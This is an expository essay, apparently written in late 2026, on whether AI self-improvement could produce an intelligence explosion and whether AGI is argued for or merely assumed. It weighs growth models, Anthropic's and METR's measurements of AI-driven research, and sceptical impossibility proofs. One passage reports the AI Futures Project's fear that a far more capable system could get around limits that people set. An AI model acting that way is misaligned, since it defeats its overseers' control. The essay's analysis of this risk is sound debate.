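Each doubling of $S$ now multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda-\beta}$. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, this factor is $2^{0.1} \approx 1.07$, so each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before. With $\beta = 0.8$, it is $2^{-0.2} \approx 0.87$, so each doubling takes about 15% longer. The table assumes the first doubling takes a year.

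| | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.6$ | $\beta = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the tenth doubling | 6 months | 1 year | 3.5 years |
| Time for $S$ to grow a thousandfold | 7.5 years | 10 years | 20 years |
| Time for $S$ to grow a millionfold | 11 years | 20 years | 101 years |

If $\beta$ is 0.5, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would fit into 15 years. This is hyperbolic growth, the source of the word "singularity". Nothing physical can grow without limit, so the curve must eventually flatten into an S shape. The model can describe only the period before the curve flattens.

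Growth with a 7% gain per doubling is also far from an overnight explosion. If the first doubling takes two months instead of a year, every time in the table falls to a sixth, and $S$ grows a thousandfold in about 15 months.

Progress accelerates if $\lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that this ratio is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2, the same as in the first column. The range includes values well below 1, at which the loop would slow down. They thought that fully automating AI research was about 60% likely to produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about 20% likely to produce more than ten. All these estimates rest on judgment as much as measurement.

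Ideas do get harder to find. Economists estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers at the same cost after little more than a year of growth in effective compute. This is a good answer to the claim that progress must slow down soon, but a weaker reason to expect an explosion. $\beta$ depends on how much researchers have already discovered, not on how many years have passed, so a much larger workforce would use up the easy ideas sooner.

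### Do experiments need too many chips?

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and large tests need many chips. A million artificial researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results if the supply of chips did not grow.

The model can include this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that research effort depends 70% on thinking and 30% on computing power for experiments, so that $R$ is proportional to $S^{0.7}$ when the number of chips is fixed. With $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the exponent of $S$ in the growth rate is then

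$$0.7 \times 0.6 - 0.5 = -0.08.$$

Each doubling takes about 6% more time than the last, so progress now slows in the case where it had accelerated. With these values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$, progress accelerates only if thinking accounts for more than 83% of research effort.

The evidence on how well research effort can substitute for compute is contradictory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, fits two models to data on four leading AI developers from 2014 to 2024. In the first model, researchers and compute could substitute for each other, but in the second, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, each was of little use without the other.

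Better software can also make experiments cheaper. In a video for potential investors that Willison (2026) transcribed, Anthropic predicts that Claude will eventually discover such savings entirely by itself. Because the company is about to sell shares, this prediction is best treated as a hope. A trick that works in a small, cheap experiment also may not work in the largest training runs, where testing it is expensive.

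The philosopher David Thorstad raises a more general objection in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that sustained accelerating growth is a very strong assumption and that its supporters have given too little evidence for it. Good ideas get harder to find, some part of the process usually becomes a bottleneck, and resources run short. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only roughly linear improvement, for example in the strength of chess programs. If intelligence behaves the same way, $S$ could explode while the system's abilities improve at an ordinary pace. The scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues is consistent with this, since a millionfold increase in compute only halves a model's loss. In the table, that increase takes 11 years even in the accelerating case.

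Thorstad makes a good case against assuming an intelligence explosion by default. But superintelligence doesn't require growth that lasts forever. If a system started near expert level, growth that stopped after ten doublings could still be enough.

### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic has published more about its own use of AI in research than any other large developer (by some distance, the most detailed numbers). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, both from 2026, include these results:

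| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Low single digits before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in spring 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | About 26% in late 2025 | 76% in May 2026 |
| Speedup of a small model's training code | About 3 times in May 2025 | About 52 times in April 2026 |
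| Share of AI research and development that Claude led | Under 1% in February 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |

Several of these numbers are less impressive than they look. Anthropic acknowledges that lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. Anthropic's own models judged whether the coding tasks had succeeded and supplied the ratings behind the 26% figure. That figure covers work done under human supervision. The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, though a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the same code four times as fast.

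Still, the change has been quick. In August 2025, most employees in a survey by Anthropic said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work to Claude.

Claude is much better at carrying out research than at choosing its direction. In one experiment, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

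Anthropic also tested judgment directly. It found 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judging Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

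Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If people only set research directions, which is a small part of the work, each of them could steer far more research. But the company has already run into Amdahl's law, because human review became a new bottleneck as Claude wrote more code.

### How much faster is AI progress as a result?

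In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that the model Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they could without AI. Overall progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because it also depends on chips. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work five times as fast to double the pace of progress. It puts the required speedup at about eight times under the AI Futures Project's model and about 40 times under Anthropic's own estimate.

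If progress grows as a fixed power of researchers' speed, these estimates lead to quite different results for a fourfold speedup:

| Speedup of researchers needed to double progress | Pace of progress if researchers are 4 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 5 times (Redwood Research) | 1.8 times |
| 8 times (AI Futures Project) | 1.6 times |
| 40 times (Anthropic) | 1.3 times |

The fourfold figure is doubtful. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. The same review warns that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

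The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR studied internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR attributed much of the acceleration to AI. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, where AI is strongest, and outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

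Progress can also speed up for reasons other than self-improvement. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The speedup coincided with the rise of reasoning models and reinforcement learning, at a time when AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code. Faster progress alone is therefore poor evidence that the self-improvement loop has started.

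Anthropic also has reasons to emphasize its progress. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw some marketing in *When AI builds itself*, along with "a lot of very sincere beliefs". Even on a generous reading, the measurements show only that AI makes research faster, and not yet whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner, which depends on $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

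### Could superhuman research come before AGI?

By the DeepMind definitions, superintelligence can't come before AGI, because a system that beats huge groups of experts at virtually everything also matches the median person at most things. Under other pairs of definitions, it could. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires only superhuman cognitive performance, so a system without a robot body could meet it and still fail the standard of Grace and colleagues, which includes surgery and plumbing.

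The more important possibility is that AI becomes superhuman at AI research while still bad at things most people can do. The self-improvement loop requires a system that can write code, design experiments and interpret the results, but not one that can run a shop or remember a customer for a year. Developers are working hardest on the research skills because they use them every day.

Suppose, with invented dates, that AI surpasses the best human AI researchers in 2028 but doesn't retain what it learns from experience until 2031. If AGI requires human-level performance in every mental ability, it arrives in 2031. By then AI has been improving itself for three years, and its strongest abilities may be far beyond any person's. Superintelligence could follow within months, mainly because of this earlier self-improvement.

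Good research judgment may instead depend on the same broad understanding that current models lack in ordinary work. AGI would then have to come before superintelligence, and AI would remain a very fast assistant until it became more general. Claude's poor results against strong human decisions fit this view, but its improvement from 51% to 64% on the other set suggests that its judgment may be improving like other skills.

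### Is AGI a milestone at all?

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists known for their skepticism about AI hype, think the arrival of AGI would not be an important event in itself. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argue that AI's effects don't change suddenly at any threshold of ability. A nuclear test is unmistakable and its military importance is immediately obvious, but they see no equivalent moment for AGI. Its economic effects would depend on how quickly businesses reorganized to use it, which could take decades, and its dangers would depend partly on how much power people gave it. A company's announcement that it had built AGI would therefore give other businesses and governments no particular reason to act.

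OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 fits this argument well. By then no contract depended on it, and nobody could agree whether it was true.

Kapoor and Narayanan see AI as a "normal technology". As Genewein and colleagues describe this view, AI's effects may be profound, but they would be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

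The AI Futures Project expects abrupt change. Its reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), pointed out that people had taken up AI unusually fast, even in cautious professions such as medicine. The group also expects the decisive changes to happen inside AI companies, which don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt anything. A chart that Willison describes supports this second point. It shows that the median OpenAI researcher used almost no paid computing for coding agents in February 2026, but about $600 worth a day by late August.

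Both sides could be partly right, since AI could transform AI research within a few years and still change most people's lives slowly. Anthropic similarly argues that fully automated self-improvement could not reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. The two sides still disagree about whether a system that had improved itself very quickly would stay within limits set by slower institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan think people can keep control over how much power AI gets, while the AI Futures Project fears that a much more capable system could get around those limits.

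People who expect abrupt change don't need AGI to be a milestone either. For them, the important event is the automation of AI research, which could begin before AGI. Sarma and colleagues suggest that once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners should reconsider any assumption of a long wait. Claude's 26% is about half of that threshold, if the two percentages measure the same thing.

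Some developers want thresholds that would trigger a slowdown. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve, but he described drawbacks. One is that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which could make a model much better at AI research without bringing it any closer to a limit based on loss.

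## Why is AGI often assumed rather than argued?

Proposals to slow AI down before it becomes too capable assume that it can become that capable. Many company announcements, research papers and news stories make the same assumption about AGI. Some writers have a good reason to skip the argument, but others rely on AGI coming soon without showing that it will.

### Four ways to take AGI as given

Genewein and colleagues study AI progress beyond AGI "independent of when humanity hits this milestone". They assume AGI in order to plan for what could happen if someone builds it. A reader can accept their whole analysis and still think AGI is a century away. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments plan in this way, much as defense planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This approach is reasonable as long as readers remember that AGI is an assumption,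 because an analysis of what would follow AGI is not evidence that AGI will arrive.

Companies take AGI as given when they make it their goal. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" (quoted in Belsunces Gonçalves, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, 2025). A company may pursue a goal without proving that it can reach it, but this wording assumes that AGI will arrive and leaves only its benefits in question. A drug company could likewise promise to make a cure for Alzheimer's disease available to everyone without having one. The goal still helps predict where money and talented people will go, which affects the odds of success.

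Extending a trend can also make AGI look like the next step. If effective compute kept growing at its recent rate, it would increase 10-billion-fold in another decade. Genewein and colleagues calculate that a company able to run one AI instance today could then run more instances than there are people. They write that AGI "may come into reach for our generation". Extrapolating a steady trend is reasonable, and they hedge it carefully. But this trend is in computing power, and nobody knows how much computing power, if any, would be enough for AGI. A forecaster who instead extends the trend in METR's time horizon still has to say what length of task would count as AGI.

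The assumption is weakest when "AGI" has no fixed meaning, as when Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived without defining it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, call the result an "Illusion of Consensus", in which a shared term makes people seem to agree on a goal that they actually dispute. They object to the term hiding the disagreement, not to disputed concepts as such. People also disagree about what privacy and fairness mean, and open disagreement can help those ideas adapt to new circumstances.

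*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes this point mathematically about systems that can supposedly learn anything. Suppose a learner has seen 1, 1, 1 and guesses that another 1 comes next. For every possible world where the guess is right, there is another where the next number is 0. Every learning method does equally well on average across all possible worlds, so "general learning" means nothing until someone says which tasks matter.

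### The missing argument

Written out in full, the argument that usually goes unstated has four steps:

1. Human intelligence is a physical process.
2. People can engineer physical processes that do the same things.
3. Known methods, or modest extensions of them, are enough.
4. Chips, electricity, money and data will last until someone succeeds.

If intelligence is a physical process and people can engineer such processes, AGI is possible. This argument doesn't show that AGI is close. Alan Turing could have made it in 1950, when it was just as strong as it is now. It also doesn't favor any particular method. The sun proves that nuclear fusion can release enormous amounts of energy, but not that a given reactor design will produce cheap electricity. Similarly, if no digital computer could match a person but an engineered system of living neurons could, AGI would be possible, but scaling language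 models would not produce it.

Anyone who expects AGI from scaling therefore also has to defend the claims that known methods are enough and that the inputs will last. Researchers dispute these claims when they argue about continual learning, world models or the supply of text. Replying that the brain is only a machine doesn't answer skeptics about scaling, because most of them already accept it. Yann LeCun, for example, is trying to build a machine with human-level intelligence himself.

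Some writers make the stronger claim that a digital computer, in particular, could do what the brain does. *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) bases this claim on the theory of computation. A general-purpose computer can run any algorithm, so it can run human thought if human thought is an algorithm. The paper acknowledges that the computation might need too much time or memory.

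### Do complex systems make AGI impossible?

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith claim in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They argue that human intelligence comes from a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer. They are strict materialists, so they agree that intelligence is physical, but they deny that people can engineer it.

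Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, base the formal part of their argument on ergodicity. In an ergodic process, what happens to one individual over a long time matches the average across many individuals. They illustrate the opposite with a gamble. In each round, a player's money is equally likely to grow to 1.5 times what it was or shrink to 0.6 times. The average across all players rises by 5% a round, since

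$$\frac{1.5 + 0.6}{2} = 1.05.$$

But a player who wins and loses equally often loses about 5% a round, since

$$\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949.$$

If everyone starts with 100 dollars, the average after 100 rounds is about 13,000 dollars, but a typical player has only about 50 cents. A few very lucky players account for the difference.

A related problem is that a machine learning model's low error rate on its training data guarantees a low error rate later only if the later cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings keep changing in ways that no sample of the past represents, so a model trained on the past will eventually fail.

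A physicist might answer that a computer could simulate a brain, because the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle holds that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is only a conjecture. They add that the simulation would need the starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, which nobody can measure. Even a perfect copy of one brain, they argue, couldn't predict the changing world around it.

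Requiring AGI to predict the world around it is too strict, because people can't do that either. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, argues that people deal with hurricanes and stock markets by using rough approximations, and that the best approximations of hurricanes come from computers. If rough approximations are good enough for people, they could be good enough for AI. If they aren't, then people don't cope with such systems, and AGI wouldn't have to either.

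Simon also distinguishes copying a particular brain, which AGI doesn't require, from building something of the same type. Similarly, a meteorologist can't predict to the minute when a real hurricane will reach land, but can simulate a storm that behaves as hurricanes generally do.

Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that AGI is impossible in practice with today's mathematics, not that no other mathematics could work. Rapaport also thinks they are wrong to require self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, since having fewer serious accidents than human drivers would be good enough.

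Landgrebe and Smith concede that flawed AI benchmarks, such as those with leaked answers, don't prove that machines lack general intelligence. But on October 9, 2026, they predicted that new tests would show machines unable to cope with sequences of tokens absent from their training material. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and no training material contained that proof. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics follows explicit rules and so isn't a complex system in their sense. This would protect their claim about conversation and everyday life, but not their prediction as stated.

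### Is human behavior too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept for the sake of argument that thinking is a form of computation. Some algorithm must then behave like a person. They claim to prove that nobody could find it by machine learning in a realistic amount of time.

They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, with every advantage. She has perfect data on what people do in different situations, and any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. Her program only has to match human behavior slightly more often than chance. The proof that she would still fail works by contradiction:

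1. Complexity theorists study a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. It provides samples of inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and a guarantee that one of two things is true: either a short program predicts the answers perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. On standard assumptions, no method can always work out quickly which is true.
2. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has a fast learning method.
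3. Someone could run her method on the samples from the puzzle and test the resulting program on new ones. If it beat guessing, a perfect program would have to exist. If it didn't, there would be none.
4. This would solve the puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so she can't have such a method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that looks human until someone tests it properly.

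Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, shows that the third step fails. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to work on human behavior, but the samples in the puzzle can follow almost any pattern a computer can generate quickly, including patterns no person has ever produced, so a method that is excellent at learning from people could still be useless on the puzzle.

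The same reasoning would "prove" that no program can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones, although programs can learn this easily. Human behavior has a lot of structure. Chess players, for instance, nearly always make legal moves. A learner designed to suit that structure can succeed where a blind search would fail. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behavior mathematically and show that this behavior, rather than an arbitrary pattern, is hard to learn.

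Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof. Existing models also appear to have met Dr. Ingenia's very low standard in ordinary conversation, since a fluent answer is far more human-like than a random string of letters. Van Rooij and colleagues would expect models to have some success in simple situations and fail hopelessly in complex ones. They may be right about particular abilities, but researchers would have to test those abilities to find out.

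### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report is the best-known attempt to argue explicitly for a date. She estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, using reference points, or "anchors", from biology.

The lowest anchor is the computation that a brain does while a person grows up. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations a second, and growing up takes about $10^9$ seconds (32 years), the total is

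$$10^{15} \times 10^{9} = 10^{24} \text{ operations}.$$

The highest anchor is the total computation done by animals' nervous systems over a billion years of evolution, about $10^{41}$ operations. The anchors in between mostly depend on how large a brain-like network would have to be and how much experience it would need. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and left 10% for the possibility that none of them was enough. She then combined the result with forecasts of spending, chip prices and improvements in algorithms. This gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by around 2052, though she later moved this date earlier.

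If effective compute grew tenfold a year, developers would need 17 years to get from the lowest anchor to the highest. By 2022 they had passed the lowest, $10^{24}$ operations, without producing AGI as most definitions describe it. That anchor was therefore too low, at least for the methods of the time.

Cotra's method doesn't prove that a large enough training run would work. But because she wrote down her numbers, critics can say which ones they reject. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) estimates that a brain performs $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. That would raise the lowest anchor to $10^{29}$ or more.

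### Ten probabilities that multiply to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for a forecasting contest. Sanders worked at OpenAI at the time, and both think AGI is possible and likely to come eventually. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is in use on a large scale. They divide the path to transformative AGI by 2043 into ten steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded.

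| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| An AGI costs less than 25 dollars an hour to run | 16% | 3.84% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 2.30% |
| Companies build enough chip factories and power plants | 46% | 1.06% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
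| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

The arithmetic is right. The five technical steps bring the probability down to about 1%, and the need to avoid five kinds of trouble cuts that by a further 62%, to about 0.4%. Leaving out robots would raise the result only to 0.67%.

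One objection is that the steps are correlated. Take five steps that each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that all five succeed is $0.5^5$, or about 3%. Now suppose that all five depend on how fast AI advances. In a fast world each step has a 90% chance, in a slow world each has a 10% chance, and the two worlds are equally likely. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is

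$$0.5 \times 0.9^5 + 0.5 \times 0.1^5 \approx 30\%.$$

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders try to account for this by having each estimate assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. For example, they expect a world on the way to transformative AGI to build chip factories much faster than today's world does, but also to have a higher risk of war and strict regulation. The formula is therefore correct, and critics have to show that the estimates don't adjust enough. It seems likely that they don't. If researchers had algorithms for AGI that learned faster than people, they could put those systems to work on cheaper chips and more efficient software, so 16% for the cost step looks low.

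Multiplying many probabilities can also bias the result downward. A forecaster has to give each of ten steps about 93% to reach an overall chance of 50%. People hesitate to be that confident about anything in the distant future, and ten steps at 80% each give only 11%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", though they believe they have avoided the usual mistakes.

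A list of separate requirements can also hide how success on one makes up for a shortfall on another. An algorithm that needed a thousandth of the expected computing power would cut running costs and the demand for chips and power plants.

Small changes to the individual estimates have a large effect on their product. In an invented example, the first three steps are given 90%, 80% and 60%; robots, factories, regulation and war 80% each; AI-caused delay and pandemics 95% each; and depressions 97%. The product is then about 15%, almost 40 times the original result.

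Recent price trends are a reason to raise the probability estimate for cost in particular. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected hardware to improve by no more than a factor of about 100 in 15 years. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen by an average factor of 13 a year since 2023, a rate that would produce a hundredfold fall in less than two years. Those prices are for abilities that AI already has, so they don't measure what AGI would cost, but they show that better software and competition can lower costs much faster than better chips alone.

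Even if 0.4% is far too low, the exercise is a useful warning against assuming that AI will take over most of the world's work as soon as a laboratory builds the first AGI. Factories, robots and regulators could each delay this by years.

### Do people believe in AGI because of hype?

Belsunces Gonçalves explains the assumption with a theory of "deep hype", the promise that a technology will transform civilization at some undefined time. Ordinary hype is about a product expected soon, and it fades when the product disappoints, but deep hype has no deadline to miss. It also lasts because the promise is vague. A new form of insulin has failed if it doesn't control blood sugar, whereas a technology that might do almost anything can survive the failure of any one application. Venture capitalists benefit because they can profit from a rising valuation long before a company makes money. In April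 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, a record for a private technology startup, while researchers were still disputing what AGI meant.

Some forecasts are hard to test because their timing is vague. In 2024, Sam Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, and Dario Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or take much longer. But OpenAI has set March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher, and everyone will be able to see whether it succeeds.

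The theory could explain why people would believe in AGI even if it weren't coming, but a belief that attracts money can still be true. Belsunces Gonçalves also calls AGI a fiction partly because it is "not technically feasible", citing critics such as Landgrebe and Smith without making the case. That is an assumption too, like some companies' assumption that AGI is coming.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues focus more on habits within the research field. They describe a "goal lottery", in which researchers adopt a goal because of luck or incentives rather than for good scientific, engineering or social reasons. One example they give is high scores on popular benchmarks, which bring researchers prestige and funding even when they are a poor guide to how well a system works in real use. They want researchers to replace the single goal of AGI with many specific ones.

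Their historical example could support either side. For decades, most researchers neglected neural networks for reasons that turned out to be misguided, while industry invested heavily in expert systems. Neural networks revived partly because chips suited to parallel calculation happened to be available. A field's shared assumptions can therefore be badly wrong, but in that case they held back the method that now leads. The field today also doesn't share every assumption in the argument for AGI, since most researchers in the AAAI survey doubted that scaling would be enough.

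Recent progress has made the assumption more reasonable, which is the best reply to both explanations. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and forecasts based on computing power have all moved toward earlier dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected wait for AGI had shrunk from 50 years to about five by 2025, even for definitions that include some robotics. They think the agreement between methods strengthens the evidence, and it does, though probably less than it would if the forecasters weren't reading the same news and one another's predictions. Forecasters have also tended to underestimate AI, which is another reason to take the earlier dates seriously.

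Sarma and colleagues treat the investments in AI as informed bets by people with their own money at stake, while Belsunces Gonçalves treats the same investments as a product of hype. The money makes it more likely that companies will have the chips and electricity they need for the next few years, but it doesn't show that the methods they are scaling will lead to AGI.

### Who has to prove what?

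The burden of proof depends on the claim. Someone who says AGI is possible can point to the human brain and needs little further argument, while someone who says it is impossible needs a proof, and the published attempts at one have serious gaps.

Van Rooij and colleagues say that people who call AGI inevitable must prove both that a feasible procedure for building it exists and that they have it. Nobody has done this. Guerzhoy rejects van Rooij and colleagues' theorem but agrees that there is no proof of inevitability. It would be unreasonable to demand a proof from a forecaster who gives AGI a 30% chance within ten years, but that forecaster does need evidence and a good track record. So does one who gives it less than 1%, which is a very confident prediction even when it comes from multiplying ten less confident estimates.

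A government can have good reason to prepare for AGI even if AGI is unlikely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing costs $1 billion and would prevent $100 billion of damage if AGI came. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of AGI is above 1%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of 0.4% would be too low, but the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave about 20% by 2039 for an easier definition of AGI, which would be more than enough. An investor who pays $58 billion for a data center that will be profitable only if AGI arrives needs much better odds than the government does.
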